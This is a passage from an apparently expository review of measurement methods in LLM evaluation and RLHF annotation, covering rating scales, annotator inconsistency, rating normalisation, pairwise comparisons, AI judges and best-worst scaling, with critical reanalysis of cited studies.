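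A reasonable design would use the four versions of the scale in the table above, each with and without a midpoint, and three paraphrases of the item. Collecting 20 answers to each of the resulting 24 versions takes 480 answers per item, which is too many to ask of one person but easy to collect from a model. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) offer free software, *QSTN*, that generates such variations and collects the answers. They evaluated it on more than 40 million survey responses and found that both question structure and the method of getting an answer had a significant effect.

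Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends letting models reason before they answer, sampling dozens of answers and analysing them with several measures. Khan and colleagues found that asking for reasons first could shift the ratings of cover letters considerably, so it is best to test models both with and without reasoning. They also recommend registering the study design in advance, so that researchers can't try many formats and publish the one with the most striking result.

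The Greatest Good Benchmark averages over inverted scales to cancel out a preference for high numbers, but researchers should publish the results for each version along with the average. Here are invented results for two models on the item about finishing tasks, converted so that 5 always means strong agreement.

| Version of the scale | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 means strongly agree, listed last | 4.1 | 4.9 |
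| 5 means strongly agree, listed first | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 means strongly agree, listed last | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 1 means strongly agree, listed first | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Average | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.3 | 1.9 |

Both models average 3.95, but only A agrees to about the same extent in every version. B agrees strongly when agreement comes last and is almost neutral when it comes first, regardless of which numbers stand for agreement. If a third model averaged 3.5 and varied as little as A, a researcher could say with some confidence that A agrees more than the third model. Whether B agrees more than the third model would depend on which option came last.

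## Do annotators' ratings record preferences they hold?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators score a chatbot's replies or choose between them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments for replies nobody has rated. They then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Any habits and guesses in the annotators' ratings can therefore influence what the chatbot learns to write.

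Some projects ask annotators to rate quality from 1 to 7, and others show them two replies and offer graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Its 1,500 participants talked with 21 models on topics they chose, and rated up to four replies to their first message and two replies to each later one. The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. A slider captures how much better one reply is than another, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it also adds noise to each person's scores and makes them harder to compare between people.

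In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children.

### Four explanations for a rating

Ghafouri and colleagues use both datasets to argue that researchers should check whether ratings record preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort ratings into four categories.

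| Category | Where the rating comes from | Sign in the data | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | Very different scores for the same item, on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording when the meaning stays the same | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
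| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or the scale | Scores that make no sense, such as a high one for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator holds a view, though perhaps not a firm one | Scores are stable and fit related answers and choices | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

A constructed preference reflects real considerations, so it is not pure noise, but the score depends on which consideration comes to mind. For example, an annotator who reads a neutral reply on a contested topic may notice its balance one day and its evasiveness another.

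Consistency checks also don't show whether annotators interpret a term the same way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be perfectly consistent while rating a different quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or testing whether an item works differently in different groups.

### Identical replies, different scores

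Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for near-duplicate items that the same annotator had rated more than once. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within an annotator's ratings. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. In 44 of them, the prompt, reply and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello".

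The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The constructed preferences included one annotator's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The artifacts included scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question.

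These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. They also depend on the researchers' judgment about which content could engage a preference. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to assign the categories.

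It is unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In about half the pairs, then, the annotator gave different scores to different replies, as the task asked. An appendix reports a far higher rate at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%). PRISM participants scored several replies to each message, so most of these pairs are probably different replies to the same prompt. The paper's claim that a typical annotator contradicted themselves on more than half of similar prompts appears to be based on the same pairs.

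Even the 44 identical cases may not all show a change of mind over time. After the first message, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model. Short replies such as "You're welcome" could easily be identical, and a participant who saw both on one screen might score one higher just to choose between them.

Before the conversations in PRISM, participants also rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them in general. Afterwards, they rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice of model. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings. The general ratings may not have been firm preferences. But nearly everyone had rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important, and with so little variation, the correlations for those qualities would be weak even if the preferences were firm.

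Few other annotation projects would allow even these checks. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which only 56 reported whether annotators gave the same answer twice. Results from papers that do check are hard to compare because they measure consistency differently. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), workers rated 180 words and phrases twice, from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). When a worker's two ratings differed, the average gap was 1.27 points, or 16% of the range. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability because no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But one point is a quarter of that range, and Ghafouri and colleagues' rule would count the equivalent shift on a 100-point slider, 25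 points, as inconsistent.

### The same request in different words

No PluriHarms participant rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of similar prompts. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

Similar prompts may deserve different ratings, so a participant who rates them differently isn't necessarily inconsistent. This is likely in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues generated 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven pairs differed in meaning. In one pair, for example, one prompt was about how a school records grades, and the other was about what personal details it keeps on pupils. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent"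 cases, the participant gave the prompt that the researchers considered worse a harm rating over 15 points higher. The researchers count those same answers as consistent in the appendix.

The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent provide better evidence. On these, 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Gap above 30 points |
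|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the most striking case, one participant rated one wording of the reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. But the average ratings also differ by 15 points, with the first wording rated worse. Participants may have seen a real difference, since the second prompt mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. The app prompts are more convincing evidence of inconsistent ratings. Participants on average found them equally harmful, yet more than a fifth gave them ratings over 30 points apart. However, only one of the app prompts includes a statement that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, and under Ghafouri and colleagues' criteria, a stated safety purpose should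 lower a rating.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, which is evidence against carelessness, a simpler explanation than constructed preferences. Two random positions on a slider are more than 30 points apart about half the time, so the 5% rate on the Goldman Sachs pair suggests that at most about a tenth of participants answered it at random. That much carelessness can't account for the 22% and 24% rates on the other two pairs, unless participants paid less attention to technical prompts.

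### What happens when researchers filter annotators?

To find out whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance they would expect in a random set of the same annotator's ratings:

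inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the same size

A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme are as scattered as ratings of unrelated prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. Those with lower ratios tended to give higher harm ratings (correlation −0.65).

According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points, but the appendix supports smaller effects. The 13-point figure comes from a 13.2-point gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

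To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Filtering out the inconsistent half changed only the first 17, or about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a safety dataset.

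It is less clear that the filter removes unreliable people. Suppose one annotator rates five prompts about drugs 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of how dangerous they are, and another rates all five 90. The second annotator has a ratio of 0 and looks consistent. The first looks inconsistent, but PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious prompts, so this annotator may only be paying closer attention. Someone who considers everything in a theme harmful also has little room to vary their ratings, which could explain why "consistent" annotators seem stricter.

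Filtering could also remove a minority view. Here it would remove the more permissive annotators, whatever the reason for their scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, so the filter doesn't obviously exclude one social group, but it can still exclude an opinion. They acknowledge that filtering may discard valid ratings, and suggest reviewing annotators before excluding them or giving their ratings less weight. They leave open whether any of this improves a reward model.

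Their approach is at least safer than filtering raters by agreement with the group. *QoNext* (2025) removed raters whose scores correlated below 0.5 with the group average. A rater with firm but unusual preferences would fail that test, however consistent their ratings were.

### Is an unstable rating just a weak preference?

Economists often describe unstable choices with random-utility models. In these models, each option has a fixed value to a person plus a random amount that changes with each choice, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn from those choices.

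Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but reply that such a model doesn't separate weak preferences from the absence of any preference or from changes caused by wording or order. They add that more elaborate noise models don't remove the need for this distinction, because each of the three calls for a different remedy.

Averaging many ratings corrects for missing preferences better than for wording effects. If annotators with no preference choose at random between two replies, their choices will average out to 50%, which correctly indicates no preference, although this takes many answers. Random answers do more damage on a slider. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting average 53, so a reward model trained on them would score a perfectly good greeting as mediocre. If most annotators react to a phrase in the same way, wording effects don't average out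 at all, and collecting more ratings would only make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

There is also evidence that the ratings are partly stable. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a sample of 100 ratings from one participant, it predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points. The error was 25.4 points when the examples were the group's average ratings instead. If the ratings were pure noise, a person's own ratings would not have improved the predictions. However, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning that some people give higher numbers than others, which is a response style rather than a preference.

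Repeated and reworded items would help separate these explanations, and they cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that annotators rate 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. If a project pays $0.50 for each of 10,000 ratings, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

### Same preferences, different numbers

Annotators with the same preferences can give different ratings. In an invented example, two annotators, Ana and Ben, rate three replies from 1 to 7.

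| Reply | Ana | Ben | Ana, standardised | Ben, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 5 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 5 | 1 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two annotators, Ana and Ben, both prefer reply P to Q and Q to R, but Ana's average rating is twice Ben's. This difference matters most when annotators rate different replies. If only Ben rates P and only Ana rates R, both replies get a 5, and a reward model is trained to score them equally.

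The usual correction is to standardise each annotator's scores:

standardised score = (rating − annotator's average) ÷ annotator's standard deviation

*ELQA* (2022) normalized each rater's scores because raters might agree on the ranking of answers but differ in generosity. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) explains that normalization also adjusts for how much of the range each rater uses, so the raters who give the largest numbers don't dominate the result.

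But standardising discards information. Ana may believe that all three replies are good, and Ben may believe that R is unacceptable, but their standardised scores show only how each reply compares with the others that the annotator saw. This is a serious loss for harm ratings, because a developer needs to know whether a reply is harmful, not just whether it is worse than average. The correction also assumes that Ben's stronger reactions come from a habit of using more of the scale, when he may feel more strongly about the replies.

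*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) points out that some annotators may have high average ratings because they received better items, not because they are biased. Adjusting for each item's average rating brought many of the extreme annotators closer to the rest, although a few still stood out.

Standardising each annotator's ratings can worsen the problem of non-attitudes. An annotator who wavers at random between 3 and 4 gets standardised scores of −1 and +1, as large as those of someone with firm views who uses the whole scale. For an annotator who always answers 3, the standard deviation is zero, so the standardised score is undefined.

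Other corrections avoid some of these problems:

- **Percentiles.** *ReasonEdit* (2026) replaces each rating with its position among the annotator's own ratings, because scores from 1 to 5 don't form the smooth bell curve that suits standardising. This keeps the order but still discards the overall level.
- **Explanations.** *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) converts ratings with four options into scores from 0 to 100, using the reasons that annotators wrote down. Two annotators who chose the same option for different reasons can then get different scores. The finer scale didn't reduce agreement between annotators.
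- **Instructions.** *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a project that told annotators to use the full scale and not to cluster around the middle. This may discourage lazy midpoint answers, but it also pushes people with moderate views away from the answer they would have given.

These corrections don't restore the context in which an annotator chose a score. In *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators scored images and then adjusted the scores by comparing images made from the same prompt. The reward model is given one image at a time, so it has to predict scores that depend partly on images it isn't given.

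### Separating the annotator from the item

A better correction needs items that several annotators have rated. Survey researchers sometimes use anchoring vignettes, which are fixed examples that everyone rates, to work out what each person means by a 4. The method seems to be rare in AI annotation. PluriHarms would allow something similar, because every participant rated the same 150 prompts. Its examples at 0 and 100 give participants a shared idea of the ends of the scale but don't show how each person uses the numbers in between.

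Item response models use overlapping ratings to estimate the effects of the item and the annotator together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to hate speech. Their data included ratings of 50,070 social media comments by 11,143 people, who answered ten questions about each comment, and ratings by nine AI models of up to 5,990 of those comments. The model predicts which of two neighbouring options a rater will choose:

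log(probability of option k ÷ probability of option k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ (theta) is how hateful the comment is.
- δ (delta) is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on this question. Genocide is harder than disrespect, for example.
- α (alpha) is the rater's severity, which here means reluctance to call a comment hateful.
- τ (tau) is the threshold for moving up to option k.

Suppose θ is 1.5, δ is 0.5 and τ is 0. If a rater's severity is 0, the right-hand side is 1 and the rater chooses the higher option 73% of the time. If the severity is 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the rater is equally likely to choose either option. The model attributes this difference to the raters and leaves the comment's score unchanged. Unlike standardising, it doesn't assume that everyone rated equally hateful comments.

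Sachdeva and Boudol found that scores calculated only from AI models' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as scores from people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.92. But the models didn't use the scales for dehumanisation, violence and genocide properly. The thresholds between options were out of order, so it could take a more hateful comment to move a model from option 2 to option 3 than from 3 to 4. When that happens, option 3 is never the most likely answer. The models still agreed closely with each other on the violence question, so agreement alone would not have revealed the problem. People had trouble with some of these scales too, and the dataset's creators had already reduced the genocide question to two options.

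In a test of 33 AI models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling comments hateful (a correlation of 0.52). A researcher who replaces an old AI annotator with a newer one may therefore measure a decline in hate speech that comes only from the change of annotator.

This approach suits hate speech better than preferences between chatbot replies. It assumes that everyone would put the comments in the same order and that raters differ only in severity, which is reasonable for a scale that runs from respectful speech to calls for genocide. If one annotator likes blunt replies and another likes gentle ones, no single order works for both, and the model will treat a real difference in taste as poor fit.

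## Do ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same outputs agree?

Ana and Ben, the invented annotators who gave the same three replies very different numbers, would agree completely if a researcher showed them two replies at a time and asked which was better. Pairwise comparisons avoid differences in how people use a scale, which is one reason developers often train reward models on them. They also provide a check on ratings, because an annotator who prefers reply P to reply Q should both rate P higher and choose P when the two appear side by side.

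Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two methods agree in *Peering Through Preferences*, using five replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, rated replies one at a time from 1 to 7 and also chose between pairs of them. People did the same for 500 of the pairs.

The researchers converted each pair of ratings into a verdict. Ratings of 6 and 5 became a preference for the first reply, and two 6s became "equal". If the direct comparison gave a different verdict, they counted the pair as inconsistent. By this count, the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its detailed results support this order.)

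### How much of the disagreement is real?

Someone who rates two replies 6 out of 7 and then prefers one of them has hardly contradicted themselves, because a seven-point scale is too coarse to record a slight preference between two good replies. Bansal and colleagues count this the same as picking the lower-rated reply, but their detailed results can be used to separate the two cases.

| Ratings and comparison | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
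|---|---|---|
| Both favour the same reply | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They favour opposite replies | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons favored opposite outputs in 14% of people's pairs and 9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, far less than the headline disagreement rate. But many pairs could not produce such a reversal because at least one format gave a tie. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

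Ties also mean different things for people and GPT-3.5-Turbo. People could choose "equal", but the model had to pick a reply. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Its 47% of tied comparisons therefore measure how often the order changed its choice, not how often it judged two replies equally good.

Part of the human disagreement is between annotators, because 13 people did the ratings and a different 13 did the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also checked one person's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so people using different formats disagreed about as much as people using the same one. But each verdict in the table combines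 three people's answers, which should make it steadier than one person's, so the format may still have added some disagreement.

The replies were also hard to tell apart. When people's ratings and pairwise choices favored the same reply, their ratings of the two replies differed by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.28 when they favored different replies. Better annotators may help only a little, since GPT-4's inconsistency rate was still 50%.

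Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two replies shown together. These disagreed with the ratings of replies shown one at a time on 58% of 500 pairs, although both formats used numbers from 1 to 7. Either seeing the replies together changes the judgment, or ratings of such similar replies are too noisy to agree well with any other set of judgments.

### The choice of format can change which system wins

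Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 replies and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Annotators then judged the selected replies against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared replies side by side, ordinary Alpaca replies won 33.9% of the time. The rating-trained system won 5.3 percentage points more often, and the comparison-trained system 11.2 points more often. When people rated replies separately, the gains were about 5 points for the rating-trained system and 4 for the comparison-trained one. With 553 instructions, chance can easily move a win rate by two points, so the rating-trained system's small lead here could easily be due to chance. It matters more that the comparison-trained system's lead of almost six points in side-by-side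 comparisons disappeared when people rated replies separately.

The effect was clearer in both directions when the researchers used a different kind of reward model and had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the results. Ratings favoured the rating-trained system by 47.7% to 42.0%, and comparisons favoured the comparison-trained system by 47.3% to 43.9%. The pattern remained when they converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so the difference in training methods doesn't fully explain it. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may report an improvement that ratings would not show.

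### What annotators notice in each format

Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that people rate denser replies higher but prefer more accurate ones when they compare two replies. Their main example shows the reverse. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about peeling. One reply was a short question with no blank, and the other was a long story about two people sharing an orange. Two of the three people who compared the replies preferred the story, and one of them called the short reply "kind of boring". The people who rated the replies gave the short reply about 4 and the story about 2, and complained that the story broke the instructions.

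The replies that people preferred in comparisons averaged 49.5 words, the same as the ones they rejected, so the data on length doesn't support a general preference for denser replies either.

The examples better fit a simpler account, in which people who rate a single reply check it against the instruction, while people who compare two replies look for differences between them. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers collected explanations for only 50 instructions. Different people also explained the ratings and the comparisons, so the examples don't show that anyone's attention shifts between formats.

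### The same experts, both formats

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts use both formats to remove the difference between annotators. They showed 150 Chinese paintings to 15 experts, five for each of three types of painting. The experts rated qualities such as composition from 1 to 5, and also compared pairs of paintings, with ties allowed.

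The experts agreed with each other more when they compared items than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone puts the items in the same order and near 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. There were 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the researchers report that agreement was still higher for comparisons when they used equal numbers of each.

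Like standardised ratings, comparisons show only how each item compares with the others, and collecting more data doesn't change that. The best of 50 weak paintings and the best of 50 masterpieces would both come first in their groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the order from the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 by using fixed points, which were paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

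### Why AI annotators' scores bunch together

AI annotators often use only a few numbers on a scale. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked five open-weight models to score political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Other models favoured different numbers for the same texts, so the texts alone can't explain the bunching. The favoured numbers can be anywhere on the scale, so the bunching also differs from a preference for the midpoint.

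On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. One likely cause is that some numbers are more common in training text. In one large training dataset, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". Training may also give models no incentive to vary their answers.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most replies 5 or 6, so the two replies in a pair often tied, as they did in 57% of pairs. Many of the apparent inconsistencies between its ratings and its pairwise choices may therefore arise because it used too few points on the scale.

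### Four ways to get a score from a model

Licht and colleagues tested whether other methods avoid the problem. They used three collections of texts and measured how much fear of immigration survey answers expressed, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much members of Congress were grandstanding. People had already compared thousands of pairs from each collection. The researchers turned those comparisons into reference scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength z so that

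probability that text i beats text j = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

Two texts with equal strength each win half the time, and a text that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time.

Having models compare pairs gave better measurements than using the single number a model produced. But when the prompt included five examples, the probability-weighted mean, which also improved Wang and colleagues' AI judges, generally did at least as well as comparisons. The researchers also fine-tuned much smaller models, including DeBERTa, on pairs that people had compared, after which the models could score one text at a time. The table shows how closely each method's order matched the reference order, where 1 is a perfect match.

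| Method | Immigration fear | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, comparisons | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, weighted scores | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, trained on 1,000 pairs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The success of weighted scores is fairly strong evidence for them, because the reference scores came from comparisons, which should have favoured the comparison method. However, a method can rank outputs correctly and still misjudge how far apart they are. On grandstanding, Qwen's weighted scores had a typical error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for its comparisons. Weighting also did little for Llama-3.3-70B, whose scores stayed bunched together because it put nearly all its probability on one number.

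For people, the two formats agreed fairly well on these texts. Experts' direct ratings correlated with the reference scores at 0.85 for advertisements and 0.77 for survey answers. This doesn't conflict with the low agreement Bansal and colleagues found. The reference scores combine about 20 or more comparisons per text, and the texts varied widely, whereas Alpaca's replies to one instruction were often similar.

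### When comparisons mislead an AI judge

Comparisons can also make an AI judge worse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the losing reply in pairs from MT-Bench. The rewrites sounded more confident, more elaborate or more agreeable, but were meant to keep the same content. Four open-weight judges changed their verdict in about 35% of cases when they compared the replies, but in 9% when they scored each reply separately.

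A further test makes it less likely that the lower figure comes from bunched scores, where a judge gives nearly everything a 6 and so won't react to a change in style. The judges had to assess whether replies followed three formatting instructions, which software could check. When Tripathi and colleagues made the replies that broke instructions more assertive, the two largest judges became much less accurate at comparing replies but stayed about as accurate when scoring them separately. Their scores therefore depended on whether replies followed the instructions.

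The judges also rarely chose the tie option in comparisons, even when both replies followed every instruction. They chose it for only 2% to 7% of such pairs, but gave the two replies equal scores in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately.

Separate scores suit checks such as whether a reply followed a formatting instruction, which is close to a yes-or-no question. For broader judgments of quality, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that pairwise comparisons agree better with people's verdicts, even though length and tone sway them more easily. They also cite evidence that separate scores are more vulnerable to replies written to fool the judge.

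A judge that compares two good replies may also change its verdict when it repeats the comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of replies to 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict for that pair. The order of the replies was random, so it may explain some of these changes. When the judges scored the replies separately on a ten-point scale, the average scores for the two replies differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

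Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. The scores may instead understate real differences, because the replies averaged over 9 out of 10, which left little room for scores to differ. The study is small, and both judges are older models from one company. It does show that a single comparison by such a judge is weak evidence, since it took an average of 11 repetitions for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

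### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling is a compromise between rating items one at a time and comparing every pair. An annotator sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs and leave only B against C unknown. After each item has appeared in several sets, a researcher calculates its score:

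score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

If a reply appears in eight sets and is the best in five and the worst in one, it scores (5 − 1) ÷ 8, or 0.5. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale, using the same number of judgments for each, to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. The researchers repeatedly split each method's judgments into random halves, scored the terms from each half and correlated the two sets of scores. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

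Best-worst scaling's advantage was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where its reliability was 0.79, compared with 0.17 for ratings. The two methods' scores for these phrases had almost no correlation (−0.05), compared with 0.93 for all the terms, probably partly because the phrases are all positive and so differ less from one another. As with Alpaca's replies, the formats agree less when the differences are small.

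*Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) found the same dependence in model outputs. Workers judged how accurately four models had summarised news articles. For one collection, where most summaries got a 4 or 5 out of 5, split-half reliability was 0.88 for best-worst scaling and 0.46 for ratings. For another, where quality varied more, ratings were slightly more reliable, at 0.93 compared with 0.90. These figures measure how consistently the workers' judgments ranked only four models, so the small difference in the second collection may be due to chance.

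Best-worst scaling also worked for an early AI annotator. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge the intensity of emotion in tweets. On average, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 for best-worst scaling and 0.77 for pairwise comparisons. The best rating scale reached 0.62 when the model saw one tweet at a time and 0.66 when it saw four, so seeing other tweets explains only a small part of the difference. But the human scores came from best-worst scaling on the same sets of tweets, which gave that method an advantage.

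Researchers still use the method. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) collected 718 best-worst judgments from annotators on how intense the praise in various sentences was, then converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 7. Like comparisons, these scores depend on which sentences are in the collection. A sentence in the middle of the scale could still contain extravagant praise if the other sentences do too.

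### How many judgments does each method need?

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. The table shows the work for one annotator and 100 items, with two best-worst sets per item, as researchers often recommend.

| Method | Judgments | Items to read |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each item once | 100 | 100 |
| Best-worst scaling | 200 | 800 |
| Compare every pair once | 4,950 | 9,900 |

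Researchers have to show AI judges each pair in both orders, which roughly doubles the number of comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for about 25,000 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for about 46,500 comparisons. Researchers can save money by comparing only some pairs. Zhao and colleagues used half of the possible pairs, and a simulation suggested that the resulting ranking would be almost identical to the ranking from all of them.

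Best-worst scaling can need fewer judgments than ratings for the same reliability. In the study of words and phrases, it reached a reliability of 0.95 with three judgments per term, while ratings needed ten. For 100 terms, that is 300 judgments instead of 1,000. However, each best-worst judgment involves four terms, so annotators would read 1,200 terms instead of 1,000. The method may therefore save no time when annotators judge chatbot replies, which can take minutes to read, rather than words.

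A judge can't compare outputs when there is only one, as when an AI judge must approve each step of a task before the next one begins. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a way to train a judge on comparisons even though it will judge only one reply at a time in use. The judge learns from both single-reply examples and pairs built from them.

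*Command A* (2025) describes evaluations in which annotators score two replies from 1 to 5 and then say whether they are tied or one is slightly or much better. An annotator who gives both replies a 4 but calls one slightly better has probably found the scale too coarse. An annotator who gives the replies 5 and 2 but prefers the second has either made a mistake or used different standards for the scores and the comparison, and the developer can ask which.

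## Do forced choices reveal a model's preferences or create them?

Researchers also use pairwise comparisons to study a model's own preferences, where there are no human verdicts to check its choices against. A model that has to choose between a pet parrot and a coffee mug will name one whether or not it has a preference.

### Why researchers force the choice

A forced choice has no midpoint, so a model can't answer 3 to everything. It also makes hedging harder. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) point out that developers train models to avoid explicit value judgments, so open questions about taste often get evasive replies. They argue that a choice between "A" and "B" gets around this training. Enough such choices also rank the options, although each answer is only a letter.

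In their own study, Jee and Shaw had eight models each make 20,000 choices between pairs of films from a list of 200. Every model favoured films that critics admired over box-office hits that critics had ignored. GPT-5.4 chose the acclaimed film in 87.8% of these pairs, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in 70.3%. Asking the models which film they would recommend to a general audience produced a different ranking. No model has watched any of these films, so the ranking may reflect how critics write more than what a model likes. Jee and Shaw take no position on whether models have taste.

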